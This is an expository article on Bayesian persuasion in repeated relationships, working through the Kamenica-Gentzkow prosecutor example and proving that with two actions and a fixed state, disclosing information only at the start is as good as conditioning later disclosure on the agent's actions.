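# Bayesian persuasion in repeated relationships: when disclosing information only at the start is not optimal

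## The setting: a principal whose only tool is information

Bayesian persuasion is the part of economic theory that studies how one party can influence another's decision by choosing what he learns before he makes it. The party who designs the disclosure cannot lie, pay or give orders. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows what she should do when he decides only once. Many relationships last longer. An adviser who meets the same client every quarter sees what he did with her last piece of advice and can choose what to tell him next accordingly, so she can use future advice to reward him for acting as she wants. The question is whether she gains by doing this or does just as well by telling him at the start everything she ever means to tell him.

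*Contracting over persistent information* (Zhao, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2024) includes among its examples an external consultant with a firm view of what a company should do. Suppose the company's owner decides every quarter whether to keep his present product or replace it with one of two new ones, only one of which would sell. The consultant knows which, but the owner does not. She profits when he keeps the present product, so she wants him to keep it for as long as possible. A lobbyist who knows more than the politician she courts is in a similar position. So is the head of a laboratory in *Motivating Effort with Information about Future Rewards* (Liu, 2021). She knows more than her postdoctoral researcher about how much credit a project will bring him, but her control over his salary does not let her influence his effort.

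In the general theory the consultant is the principal and the owner is the agent (Kamenica and Gentzkow write "sender" and "receiver"). The fact he does not know is the state, which is either ω0 or ω1. The action she wants from him is a*, here keeping the present product. The other two actions are a0, the new product that sells in ω0, and a1, the one that sells in ω1. Zhao and colleagues use these payoffs for their running example:

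| | a0 | a1 | a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's payoff in ω0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Agent's payoff in ω1 | 0 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Principal's payoff in either state | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The owner gets 1/2 from the current product in every state. He gets 1 or 2 from the right new product and nothing from the wrong one.

### Beliefs, signals and commitment

The agent's belief p is the probability he gives to ω1. Before he hears anything, it equals the prior, p0, which is 1/3 in the example.

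A signal is a rule that gives the probability of each message in each state. The principal fixes it in advance and the agent knows it. Suppose the consultant always sends the message "second product" in ω1, while in ω0 she sends "second product" or "first product" with probability 1/2 each. The owner then expects to hear "second product" with probability 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. By Bayes' rule, his belief in ω1 after hearing it is the probability that ω1 holds and the message arrives, divided by the total probability that the message arrives, which is (1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2. If he hears "first product", his belief in ω1 drops to 0, because she sends that message only in ω0.

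His belief moves to 1/2 with probability 2/3 and to 0 with probability 1/3, so its average is still 1/3, the prior. The beliefs that a signal produces always average to the prior in this way. The literature calls such a spread of beliefs a splitting of the prior, and Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that for every spread with this average, some signal produces it. The same constraint holds from one period to the next in a long relationship. Renault explains in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* that a person who learns about a fixed unknown fact must expect his belief tomorrow to equal, on average, his belief today. The consultant therefore cannot plan to make the owner more optimistic on average, however many messages she sends.

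All of this requires the principal to commit to her disclosure rule before she sees the state. Hearing "second product" raises the owner's belief to 1/2 only because he trusts her to toss the coin in ω0. If she could pick the message after seeing the state, and if she gained from his hearing "second product", she would send it in both states and his belief would stay at 1/3. Kamenica and Gentzkow rule this out by assuming that the sender can neither distort nor conceal the result. In their leading example, a prosecutor chooses which investigation to run and must by law report its full outcome. Whether a principal can bind herself like this over many years is a separate question that becomes serious later.

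### Who moves when

With a single decision the order is short. The principal chooses a signal, and the agent sees which one she chose. A message arrives, he updates his belief, and he takes his best reply, meaning the action with the highest expected payoff at that belief. At a belief of 1/2 the owner expects 1/2 from a0, 1 from a1 and 1/2 from a*, so his best reply is a1. Then the game ends. (If two actions tie, Kamenica and Gentzkow assume he takes the one the sender likes better.)

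When the agent acts in every period, Zhao and colleagues set the game up as follows.

1. Before she learns the state, the principal commits to a policy. For each state, and for every possible record of past messages and actions, the policy gives the probabilities of the next message.
2. Chance picks the state, which never changes afterwards. The principal learns it and the agent does not.
3. In each period she sends the message that the policy calls for, he updates his belief and acts, and she sees what he did. This step repeats without end.

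The principal does not need to know the state, as long as she controls the tests that would reveal it. Liu's laboratory head, for example, might hold exclusive data sets and decide which ones the researcher gets and when. Everyone can see the result of each test.

The agent in this game learns only from the principal's messages and does not observe his own payoffs. If he did, playing a0 for a single quarter would reveal the state, since a0 yields 1 in ω0 and 0 in ω1. Renault offers a natural example of hidden payoffs, in which traders bargain over an asset whose final value is revealed only at the end. The assumption is hard to justify for a product that flops within weeks, so the consultant's story fits better if a new product takes years to prove itself.

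Payoffs in different periods also need a common scale. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a person puts on the next period relative to this one. A stream of payoffs x1, x2, x3 and so on is then worth

(1 − δ)(x1 + δx2 + δ²x3 + …).

The factor 1 − δ turns the total into a per-period average. In the example, δ is 1/2 for both parties, so the first period has weight 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on, and all the weights add up to 1. An owner who gets 2/3 in every period has an average of 2/3. If the owner chooses a* in the first two periods and never again, the consultant's average is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

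### What the information is worth to the agent

The principal cannot pay the agent, so how much she can offer him depends on two functions of his belief. The first, m(p), is his highest expected payoff in a period if he gets no further information. At belief p he expects 1 − p from a0, 2p from a1 and 1/2 from a*, and m(p) is the largest of the three. At the prior of 1/3, both new products give 2/3 and the present one gives 1/2, so m(1/3) = 2/3.

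The second function, M(p), is his expected payoff if he learns the state before he acts. He would then choose a0 in ω0 and get 1, or a1 in ω1 and get 2. So M(p) = (1 − p) × 1 + p × 2 = 1 + p, and M(1/3) = 4/3.

The difference M(p) − m(p) is the value of information. It is 2/3 at the prior, so full knowledge of the state would double what the owner earns. This difference is the most the consultant can offer him, and it is zero once he is certain of the state.

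The function m(p) also limits how hard she can punish him. If he disobeys, the worst she can do is never tell him anything again, and he then earns m(p) in each period by taking his best reply to what he already believes. Sending messages can't push his expected payoff below that level, because he is free to ignore them. Any policy in which she asks him to do something other than this best reply must therefore leave him with at least m(p) on average.

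If the owner chooses a* at the prior, he gets 1/2 instead of the 2/3 he could have expected, so he gives up 1/6 each quarter he does it. Learning the state would raise his expected payoff by 2/3 in every quarter that follows, so there seems to be plenty of room for a deal.

But information is awkward to use as a reward, because the principal cannot take it back. Suppose that on the first day the consultant sends the signal with the coin toss. The owner's best reply to "second product" is a1, which brings him 1 in expectation, and his best reply to "first product" is a0, which brings him 1. His expected payoff rises from 2/3 to 1 whatever he later does about a*, so he already has half of the value of information. The consultant can bargain only with the other half. The remaining information is worth 1/2 to him at belief 1/2, which comes about with probability 2/3, and nothing at belief 0.

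With these payoffs, an early disclosure alone cannot get the owner to choose a*. The minimum of m(p) is 2/3, at p = 1/3, because 1 − p is larger at any lower belief and 2p is larger at any higher one. Since a* gives him only 1/2, no belief would make him keep his present product for its own sake. A consultant who speaks once and then goes silent therefore earns nothing.

### Never worse, but when better?

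An upfront disclosure policy sends one signal before the agent's first action and none afterwards. Zhao and colleagues call this the KG policy, after Kamenica and Gentzkow. Under conditional disclosure, later signals depend on what the agent has done. Part of the problem of comparing the best policy of each type is easy.

In the repeated game, the principal can replicate the best upfront policy by sending the same signal before the first action and the same blank message in every later period, whatever the agent does. Nothing he does affects what he will learn, so he has no reason to depart from his best reply in any period. His belief doesn't change after the first signal, so he repeats the same action forever. The principal's average payoff per period is then exactly what she would have earned from a single decision. She can always use this policy, so the best policy that can respond to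 his actions cannot give her less. The argument requires full commitment, meaning she must be able to commit to staying silent as well as to sending signals.

Li and Lin (2025), in *Learning to Design Information*, prove the corresponding result for a model in which chance draws a new state in every period. The principal can match the best single-period payoff by repeating the same signal each period, and they give an example in which she can do strictly better. The agent tries to match one of three states, which have probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. He gets 1 if he succeeds and 0 otherwise, while the principal gets 1, 1/2 or 0 depending only on his action. The best single-period signal earns her 0.7, but over two periods she can average 0.775 if the agent cares equally about both. In the first period she recommends her favourite action regardless of the state, which gives him an expected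 payoff of 0.2 if he obeys, compared with 0.5 if he ignores her. If he obeys, she gives him enough information in the second period to raise his expected payoff then to 0.8. He is just willing to obey because his expected total over the two periods is 1 either way.

The state in that example is new each time, so the principal has new information to offer in the second period even if she told the agent everything in the first. With a fixed state, anything she discloses early is no longer available to offer later. The example shows that a strict gain is possible in a repeated relationship, but it does not settle the fixed-state case. *Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs* (2023) proves a related theorem for environments whose state changes over time. When the agent looks ahead, recommendations that depend on the past can do strictly better than any that depend only on the present situation.

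The remaining question is when conditional disclosure is strictly better than disclosing only at the start. Liu asks this about the laboratory head, who could disclose something at the start and then stay silent, or spread disclosure over time. The answer matters in practice because a conditional policy is harder to carry out. The principal has to watch what the agent does, and he has to believe that she will disclose what she promised in a later period, even though she would then prefer not to. If the conditional policy brings her no gain, she should disclose only at the start.

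### Where the idea comes from

The mathematics of Bayesian persuasion was developed before the subject had that name. Between 1966 and 1968, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, partly with Richard Stearns, wrote a set of reports for the American disarmament agency that were not published as a book until 1995. According to Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, one of their main worries was that a side that uses its secret knowledge also reveals it, which could be disastrous in the long run. They modelled this as an infinitely repeated game between two players, only one of whom knows which game they are playing. The splitting of beliefs comes from this work, as does the concave closure, the geometric device for finding the best splitting.

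In the game they studied, the informed player discloses upfront, revealing information only in the first period and then playing in a way that reveals nothing more, as *Markovian Persuasion with Two States* (2022) points out. But their game was zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gained the other lost, so neither could gain from a bargain. The interests of a consultant and her client are not directly opposed in this way, so the result does not automatically apply to them.

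Accounts differ slightly on how much Kamenica and Gentzkow added. They describe Aumann and Maschler's problem as mathematically analogous to their own, partly because its equilibrium concept implicitly allows for commitment. Forges disputes this because Aumann and Maschler's informed player knows the state when he acts and cannot bind himself to a rule, whereas the designer in Bayesian persuasion chooses her experiment before she knows the state and can guarantee that it will run as announced. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) draws the same distinction, crediting Aumann and Maschler with the technique and Kamenica and Gentzkow with the formulation with commitment.

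Later work studied information as a reward for continued effort. In *Moving the Goalposts* (Ely and Szydlowski, 2020), a principal first makes an agent hopeful that a task is easy. If the task is hard, she tells him only after he has worked long enough to be close to finishing. The agent repeatedly chooses whether to continue or quit for good. Zhao and colleagues let the agent choose freely from any finite set of actions in every period, and they found an optimal policy for a state that takes two values and never changes.

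## Finding the best disclosure when there is only one chance

Whether a conditional policy is worth using depends on how much the principal can get from the best upfront policy, so the first step is to find the best signal for a single decision. When there are two states, the principal can do this with Kamenica and Gentzkow's method by drawing straight lines on a graph.

### The prosecutor and the judge

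In Kamenica and Gentzkow's leading example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant. The prosecutor is the principal, the judge is the agent and a* is conviction. Let ω0 be guilt and ω1 innocence, so p is the judge's probability that the defendant is innocent. (Kamenica and Gentzkow track the probability of guilt, which is 1 − p.) The prior is p = 0.7.

The judge gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whatever the truth. At belief p the judge expects 1 − p from convicting and p from acquitting, so he convicts if p is at most 1/2. (At exactly 1/2 the two verdicts tie, and he takes the one she prefers.)

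The prosecutor's signal is her investigation: whom she subpoenas, which forensic tests she orders, what she asks an expert witness. If she discloses nothing, the judge acquits everyone, because the probability of innocence is 0.7, which is above 1/2. If her investigation always uncovers the truth, he convicts exactly the 30 percent of defendants who are guilty. She can raise the conviction rate to 60 percent with a less precise investigation.

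### Choosing beliefs instead of signals

The principal has infinitely many investigations to choose from, since each can have any number of results, with any probabilities in each state. Proposition 1 of Kamenica and Gentzkow simplifies the search in two ways. The principal loses nothing by using only messages that recommend an action, provided the agent wants to follow them. She can also choose a distribution of posterior beliefs before working out the signals that produce it, as long as those beliefs average to the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow call such a distribution Bayes plausible.

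The proof for recommendations merges the messages that lead to the same action. Suppose three possible results of an investigation lead the judge to convict, leaving him with beliefs of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The prosecutor replaces all three with the single message "convict". The judge's belief is then a weighted average of the three, so it lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and he still convicts. This works for any action because the agent's expected payoff from each action is a straight line in p. If one action is at least as good as the others at several beliefs, it is at least as good at any average of them. The agent takes each action with the same probability in each state as before, so the principal's payoff does not change. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, use "obedience" for the condition that the agent wants to follow each recommendation.

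To prove the claim about beliefs, Kamenica and Gentzkow construct the signal. Suppose the principal wants the agent to hold belief q with probability t, as one part of a Bayes-plausible spread. She assigns a message to q and sends it with probability

- qt / p0 in ω1
- (1 − q)t / (1 − p0) in ω0.

In each state, these probabilities must add up to 1 across all the messages. In ω1 their sum is the average belief divided by p0, and the average belief is p0, so the sum is 1. The same reasoning works in ω0. Each message must also lead the agent to the belief she intended, q. The probability that the state is ω1 and he receives the message is p0 × qt / p0 = qt. For ω0 it is (1 − q)t, so he receives the message with total probability t. By Bayes' rule, his belief is then qt / t = q.

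### The procedure

The principal can now choose among Bayes-plausible spreads instead of signals. She can find the one with the highest expected payoff in four steps.

1. Write her payoff as a function of the agent's belief, v(p). For each p, find his best reply and enter what she gets from it. For the prosecutor, v(p) is 1 up to p = 1/2 and 0 above it.
2. Draw the concave closure V(p), the smallest concave function that lies on or above v(p). (A function is concave if a straight line between two points on its graph never rises above the graph.) The prosecutor's V(p) stays at 1 up to p = 1/2. From there it falls in a straight line to 0 at p = 1, so on that stretch V(p) = 2(1 − p).
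3. Read off the value at the prior. Here V(0.7) = 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.
4. Find the beliefs that support this point and recover the signal from them. The sloping line meets the graph of v(p) at p = 1/2 and p = 1, so these are the two beliefs. If t is the probability of the first, then t × 1/2 + (1 − t) × 1 = 0.7, which gives t = 0.6.

The closure gives the principal's best expected payoff because straight lines between points on the graph represent signals. When a signal splits the prior into two beliefs, the line representing it joins her payoffs at those beliefs. The line's height at the prior is her expected payoff, since the weights that average the beliefs to the prior also average the payoffs. She therefore wants the line that is highest at the prior, and V(p0) is that height. With two states, she never needs more than two beliefs. More generally, Kamenica and Gentzkow show in their 2009 working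 paper that a best signal never has to lead to more different actions than there are states.

Now the prosecutor can compute her investigation. The message "convict" should have an overall probability of 0.6 and lead to a belief of 1/2 that the defendant is innocent. She therefore sends it with probability (1/2 × 0.6) / 0.7 = 3/7 if he is innocent and (1/2 × 0.6) / 0.3 = 1 if he is guilty. The message "acquit" should have an overall probability of 0.4 and lead to a belief of 1 that he is innocent, so she sends it with probability (1 × 0.4) / 0.7 = 4/7 if he is innocent and 0 if he is guilty.

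Out of 100 defendants, the messages then come out as follows:

| | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Convict" | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| "Acquit" | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The beliefs follow from Bayes' rule. Of the 60 defendants with the message "convict", 30 are innocent, so p = 30/60 = 1/2 and the judge is just willing to convict. All 40 with the message "acquit" are innocent, so p = 1 and he acquits. He convicts 60 percent of defendants although he knows that 70 percent are innocent. The prosecutor has not deceived him, because he knows how she designed the investigation and that half of the people he convicts are innocent.

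The judge gains nothing from this investigation. With no investigation, he acquits everyone and gets 70 of 100 verdicts right. With this one, he rightly convicts 30 defendants and rightly acquits 40, so he still gets 70 right. A fully revealing investigation would have let him get all 100 right.

### The same answer without a graph

Bergemann and Morris solve problems of this kind by writing down the obedience conditions. Let g be the probability that the prosecutor recommends conviction when the defendant is guilty, and i the probability that she recommends it when he is innocent. The judge obeys "convict" if it is at least as likely to come with guilt as with innocence:

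0.3g ≥ 0.7i.

She wants to maximize 0.3g + 0.7i. Raising g increases this sum and loosens the condition, so she sets g = 1. The condition then limits i to at most 3/7, as before. The judge also obeys "acquit", since only innocent defendants get it.

In their own example, a government wants a firm to invest. The good and bad states are equally likely. The firm loses 1 by investing in the bad state and earns x by investing in the good one, where x is between 0 and 1, so it does not invest without further information. The government does best by always recommending investment in the good state and recommending it with probability x in the bad one. With x = 0.55, the firm invests with probability 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0.55 = 0.775. The graph also gives 0.775. If p is the probability of the bad state, the firm invests when p is at most 0.55/1.55, and the best split of the prior of 1/2 puts probability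 0.775 on p = 0.55/1.55 and 0.225 on p = 1.

Obedience conditions are linear, so standard linear programming can handle them even when there are many states. Kamenica and Gentzkow concede that v(p) is easy to draw only for two or three states. With two states, though, the graph shows the answer for every prior at once. If only 10 percent of defendants were guilty, for example, the judge would convict V(0.9) = 20 percent of all defendants.

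### When disclosure helps

The principal gains from disclosure exactly when V(p0) is above v(p0). Kamenica and Gentzkow also give a test that doesn't require drawing a graph. She can gain only if there is information she would share, meaning a belief that, if she privately held it, she would rather have the agent act on than the prior. For the prosecutor, proof of guilt is an example. If such information exists, she is sure to gain provided the agent's best action at the prior beats every alternative by a clear margin.

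The margin lets her sometimes deliver good news without the bad news changing the agent's action. Suppose the prosecutor's investigation very occasionally proves guilt and otherwise raises the judge's belief that the defendant is innocent from 0.7 to 0.71. He would have acquitted at 0.7 and still acquits at 0.71, so the bad news does her no harm. The good news arrives with probability 1 − 0.7/0.71, or about 1.4 percent, and always brings a conviction. When the agent has finitely many actions, the margin is missing only at the rare beliefs where two actions tie. The gain can still be very small if he has many actions.

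If the prior probability of innocence were 0.4, the judge would convict without any evidence, so the prosecutor should disclose nothing.

The shape of v(p) can also determine how much to disclose. If v(p) is concave, it equals its closure, so no disclosure is best at every prior. If it is convex, the highest line joins the two ends of the graph, at p = 0 and p = 1, and full disclosure is best. The working paper gives two extreme examples. If the principal has the same payoffs as the agent, v(p) equals m(p), his best expected payoff without further information. Since m(p) is the highest of several straight lines, it is convex, and she should tell him everything. If her payoffs are the exact opposite of his, v(p) is −m(p), which is concave, and she should tell him nothing.

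Kamenica and Gentzkow work out a case between these extremes, in which a lobbyist decides whether to commission a study for a politician. The politician wants his policy to match the state ω. The lobbyist wants αω + (1 − α)ω*, where ω* is a fixed policy that her industry favours and α, between 0 and 1, measures how far her ideal policy follows the facts. Each loses the square of the distance between the actual policy and their own ideal. The politician sets the policy equal to E, the state he expects given his belief, so the lobbyist's payoff at that belief is (2α − 1)E² plus terms whose average no signal can change. This payoff is convex if α is above 1/2, so she should commission a fully revealing study, and concave if α is below 1/2, so she should commission none. Her choice does not depend on ω*, however extreme it is. In this model, an industry gains nothing from a slanted study when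 the politician is rational. Kamenica and Gentzkow take the apparent slant of industry-funded research as a possible sign that one of the assumptions fails in practice, perhaps the politician's rationality or the lobbyist's inability to distort results.

### Two marks of a best signal

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that two features of the prosecutor's investigation are general. If the agent takes the principal's worst action, he is certain that it is the right one for him. At any intermediate belief, he is indifferent between two actions.

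The first holds because the prosecutor could otherwise gain by disclosing more. If the judge acquits while he still thinks the defendant might be guilty, she could reveal guilt in the cases where it is present. She would gain some convictions and lose nothing in the remaining cases, since acquittal is already the worst outcome for her.

The second mark holds because, if the judge strictly prefers to convict, the prosecutor can move his belief a little towards the prior without changing his verdict, and a belief nearer the prior can come up more often. The same argument covers any belief, even a certain one, that leads to the best action she can hope for. The second mark applies only if she gains from disclosure, and Kamenica and Gentzkow also have to exclude a coincidence in which she is indifferent to the change.

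Both marks help check a proposed answer. Suppose a proposed investigation yields "convict" for all 30 guilty defendants and 10 of the 70 innocent ones. After "convict", the judge believes the defendant is innocent with probability 10/40 = 1/4. He strictly prefers to convict at that belief, so the proposal fails on indifference. The prosecutor can raise the number of innocent defendants in the "convict" group from 10 to 30.

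Now suppose the proposal is to send "convict" for 20 guilty and 20 innocent defendants. The judge is indifferent after "convict", as the best disclosure requires. But "acquit" covers 10 guilty and 50 innocent defendants, so he acquits with a belief of only p = 5/6 that the defendant is innocent. Moving those 10 guilty defendants to "convict" raises convictions from 40 to 50 and lowers p after "convict" to 20/50 = 2/5. The judge now strictly prefers to convict, so the prosecutor can add 10 more innocent defendants to that message, which brings convictions back to 60.

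Silence fails the certainty test because the judge acquits at a belief of 0.7, when he is still uncertain. Full disclosure passes that test but fails the indifference test, because at p = 0 the judge strictly prefers to convict, which is the principal's best action. Only the beliefs 1/2 and 1 pass both tests, and the prior then fixes their probabilities. In problems with more actions, a poor signal may pass both tests, so they can rule out a proposal but can't prove that it is best. To prove that, the principal has to compare her expected payoff with V(p0).

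The same marks appear in another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, in which a firm decides how much customers can learn about a product before they choose whether to buy it. Under the best signal, customers who don't buy are sure that the product is not for them, and those who buy are only just willing to. A car dealer might tell some visitors that a model would not suit them, because this makes the rest more likely to believe him.

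### What the model leaves out

The prosecutor cannot pay the judge, change what a verdict is worth to him, or make a contract that rewards him for convicting. When an action cannot be written into a contract, most contract theory relies on paying for results that depend on the action or on deciding who owns what. Kamenica and Gentzkow present control over the agent's information as another way to influence the action.

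She also has only one decision to influence. In their working paper, Kamenica and Gentzkow consider two ways of adding rounds. In the first, the principal sends several messages in sequence and the agent acts once, at the end. This gains her nothing, because his beliefs when he acts must still average to the prior, and a single signal could produce the same distribution of beliefs. In the second, he acts after every message. Her payoff then depends on his beliefs at every stage and on how they are linked, which they call "much more complicated". They guess that she could still limit herself to something like truthfully reporting everything she learns, provided that what she learns can depend on his past actions, but they do not attempt the extension. Zhao and colleagues do attempt it, and their principal can write something like a contract that rewards the agent's actions with information.

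The model assumes commitment, and the prosecutor's 60 percent conviction rate depends on it. The working paper proves that without commitment, a principal whose payoff does not depend on the state can credibly send different messages only if she is equally happy with the actions they lead to. The prosecutor prefers conviction to acquittal, so without commitment she would win no convictions. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that commitment is often realistic. American prosecutors have a constitutional duty to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and medical researchers must register a trial before they enrol anyone if they want a major journal to consider it. The prosecutor also has no reason to order further tests after seeing the first results, since v(p) already equals V(p) at each belief her best signal produces.

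Finally, the judge has no other source of evidence. He is indifferent when he convicts, so even a little independent evidence after the message "convict" would be useful to him. Kamenica and Gentzkow can allow for this by averaging v(p) over what he might learn, but the second mark may then fail. Bergemann and Morris show that the more the agent already knows, the fewer outcomes the principal can bring about, and that she has no influence if he knows the state.

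### The consultant's best single disclosure

The company owner's best reply is never a*, and the consultant earns nothing from his other two actions, so v(p) = 0 at every belief p. The concave closure of v is then also 0 everywhere, so V(1/3) = 0 and the best single disclosure earns the consultant 0.

Every signal attains this value, so silence, partial disclosure and full disclosure are equally good. The signal with the coin toss from the opening example is therefore also optimal, even though it brings the owner to belief 1/2, where he strictly prefers a1. The indifference mark does not apply, because disclosure cannot help her and there is no information she would share.

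No evidence about the state would ever persuade him to choose a*. If he picked a0 with probability 2/3 and a1 with probability 1/3, his expected payoff would be 2/3 in both ω0 and ω1, which is more than the 1/2 he gets from a* in either state. Kamenica and Gentzkow exclude actions like a* by assuming that each action is a best reply at some belief.

The zero comes from the low payoff of a*, not from the number of actions. Suppose the present product earned the owner 3/4 and the prior were 1/2. He would then choose a* at beliefs between 1/4 and 3/8, where neither 1 − p nor 2p exceeds 3/4. At the prior he would choose a1, so the consultant would earn nothing by staying silent. Her v(p) would be 1 on that interval and 0 elsewhere, and the highest line over the prior would run from p = 3/8 to p = 1. The weight t on p = 3/8 solves t × 3/8 + (1 − t) = 1/2, so t = 4/5, and a single disclosure would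 get him to keep the product with probability 0.8.

Zhao and colleagues point out that, with the original payoff of 1/2, the consultant can earn something only if what she discloses depends on the owner's past actions.

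## Two available actions: why disclosing at the start stays optimal

The prosecutor is better placed than the consultant because a single disclosure already wins her convictions, so it is less obvious that she could gain by spreading her evidence over time. The number of actions available to the agent is the first thing to check in a repeated problem like hers. Zhao and colleagues prove that if he has only two, no conditional policy does better than the best upfront disclosure.

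Kamenica and Gentzkow choose the best of all splits of the prior, so their signal is optimal for a single decision. This does not show that the signal beats policies in which the agent is asked to take a* at a belief where he would rather do something else, and is rewarded afterwards with information.

After the message "convict", the judge puts the probability of innocence at 1/2, so the prosecutor could still offer him the truth, which would raise his expected payoff from 1/2 to 1. But he already convicts at that belief, so she has no reason to reward him. After "acquit", she would want to reward him for convicting, but he already knows that the defendant is innocent, so she has no information left to offer. To use information as a reward, she has to withhold more of it at the start.

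### A judge who rules every period

A criminal verdict comes only once, so suppose the judge decides in every period whether to keep the same suspect in custody. "Convict" now means one more period of detention, and "acquit" means a period without detention. The suspect's guilt or innocence never changes, and the judge learns nothing about it from his own rulings. The payoffs and the prior of 0.7 are the same as before, and both parties have a discount factor of 1/2.

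If the prosecutor discloses upfront, the judge convicts with probability 0.6 in every period, so her average is 0.6.

In the 2021 working version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues work out a conditional policy for these payoffs that has three steps when the prior is 0.7.

1. Before the first ruling, the prosecutor clears an innocent suspect with probability 1/7 and never clears a guilty one. The overall probability of this is 0.7 × 1/7 = 0.1, and the judge then acquits forever. Otherwise his belief in innocence falls to 0.6/0.9 = 2/3.
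2. At that belief, she asks him to convict in the first period.
3. If he does, she reveals the truth before the second ruling. If he refuses, she never tells him anything again.

Out of 100 suspects, the judge convicts 90 in the first period, 60 of whom are innocent. From the second period on, he convicts only the 30 who are guilty. The first period has weight 1/2 and all later periods together have the other 1/2, so the prosecutor's average is 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/2 × 0.3 = 0.6, the same as before.

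The judge is indifferent between going along with this and refusing. If he convicts at belief 2/3, he expects 1/3 in the first period and 1 in every later one, because he will then know the truth. His average is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1 = 2/3. If he refuses, he acquits forever at belief 2/3 and also gets 2/3. The prosecutor cannot skip the first step, because at a belief of 0.7 the judge would get only 1/2 × 0.3 + 1/2 × 1 = 0.65 from convicting once, compared with 0.7 from acquitting.

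A more patient judge would accept a worse first period. If both parties have a discount factor of 0.9, the prosecutor can stay silent before the first ruling and still get him to convict with certainty. Afterwards she clears the suspect with overall probability 4/9. With the remaining probability of 5/9, the judge's belief is 0.46, and he convicts forever without further reward. Her average payoff is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 5/9, which is again 0.6.

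| Policy | Convictions in the first period | Convictions in each later period | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upfront, any δ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Conditional, δ = 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Conditional, δ = 0.9 | 1 | 5/9 | 0.6 |

### Why 60 percent is the ceiling

The tie is easiest to explain by counting the judge's right and wrong rulings. The discounted frequency of an event is the sum, over all periods, of its probability in each period times that period's weight. Let g be the discounted frequency with which he convicts a guilty suspect, and i the discounted frequency with which he convicts an innocent one. He is right when he convicts the guilty or acquits the innocent, so his average payoff is g + (0.7 − i).

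The judge could get 0.7 by ignoring the prosecutor and always acquitting. Any policy he goes along with must therefore satisfy g + 0.7 − i ≥ 0.7, so i is at most g. The suspect is guilty with probability 0.3, so g is at most 0.3, and the total frequency of convictions, g + i, is at most 0.6.

The prosecutor must match each wrongful conviction with a rightful one of the same weight, and the rightful ones have a total weight of at most 0.3. She can move wrongful convictions earlier, as she does in the conditional policies, but then she gets fewer of them later. The upfront signal already reaches the limit, with 30 innocent suspects convicted alongside the 30 guilty ones in every period.

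### The general proof

The same reasoning works for any two actions. Call the agent's other action a†. Three numbers are enough to describe what a policy does, however complicated it is:

- λ* is the discounted frequency of a*.
- p* is the agent's average belief when he takes a*, with each period weighted in the same way.
- p† is his average belief when he takes a†.

In the conditional policy with δ = 1/2, λ* is 0.6. The judge convicts an innocent suspect with probability 0.6 in the first period and never again, so wrongful convictions have a discounted frequency of 1/2 × 0.6 = 0.3, and p* is 0.3/0.6 = 1/2. He acquits only innocent suspects, so p† is 1. The best upfront signal gives the same values of λ*, p* and p†.

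The agent's beliefs average to the prior in every period, and the weights of all the periods add up to 1. It follows that

λ*p* + (1 − λ*)p† = p0.

Now let u(a, p) be the agent's expected payoff from action a at belief p. This is a straight line in p, so his average payoff from an action over many beliefs equals his payoff from it at the average belief. A policy therefore gives him a total of

λ*u(a*, p*) + (1 − λ*)u(a†, p†).

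Zhao and colleagues use this expression to show that every policy has an upfront signal that matches it.

1. **The agent gets at least m(p0).** He can always ignore the messages.
2. **At p*, a* is at least as good as a†.** Suppose a† were better. Then the agent's total would be less than λ*u(a†, p*) + (1 − λ*)u(a†, p†). By the averaging rule this equals u(a†, p0), his payoff from taking a† in every period, and that is at most m(p0). He would be getting less than m(p0), which step 1 rules out.
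3. **At p†, a† is at least as good as a*.** The argument is the same with the two actions exchanged. If a* were better at p†, he would do better by always taking a*.
4. **One signal does the same job.** Before the first period, let the principal split the prior into p* with probability λ* and p† with probability 1 − λ*. The beliefs average to p0, so a signal with this effect exists. By steps 2 and 3, the agent is willing to take a* forever at p* and a† forever at p†.

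(If λ* is 0 or 1, he always takes the same action, one of the two average beliefs is missing, and the principal sends no signal.)

Under the new policy, the agent takes a* with the same discounted frequency and at the same average belief as under the old one. The principal's payoff is therefore the same, even if a* is worth more to her in one state than in the other. Any policy can be replaced this way, so none can earn her more than the best upfront signal, which is the one she would choose for a single decision.

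Step 2 concerns only the average belief. In the example, the judge convicts at belief 2/3, where he prefers to acquit, and later at belief 0, where he prefers to convict. He is indifferent at the average of 1/2. The proof uses the agent's incentives only once, at the start. So even if the judge could sign a binding contract before the first ruling, promising to obey every later request, he would not agree to one that gave the prosecutor more than 0.6.

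In the working version, Zhao and colleagues also confirm the tie by direct calculation. Let a* be the agent's best action in ω0, and let p̄ be the highest belief at which it is still a best reply. At any prior above p̄, the best upfront policy and their own conditional policy both give the principal

(1 − p0)/(1 − p̄) × her expected payoff from a* at p̄.

For the prosecutor this is 0.3/0.5 × 1 = 0.6. The formula does not include the discount factor. The paper calls it somewhat surprising that both policies are optimal for any discount factor.

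### Choosing between policies that tie

When the two policies tie, upfront disclosure is preferable because it is easier to carry out. The prosecutor's conditional policy works only if the judge trusts her to keep her promise. Once he has convicted at belief 2/3, she is supposed to reveal the truth, after which he convicts with probability 1/3. She would rather run a new investigation that splits the belief into 1/2 and 1, because he would then convict with probability 2/3 in every later period. A judge who suspects this will not convict in the first place. Similarly, Liu points out that in his own model, the principal does not need to be able to commit to a whole sequence of signals when a single disclosure is optimal.

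### What the proof relies on

Besides the two actions, the proof uses three features of the problem.

- **The state is fixed.** This keeps the agent's average belief at p0 in every period. If the state drifted, his average belief would drift with it, and a single split of the prior could not reproduce a policy that runs over many periods.
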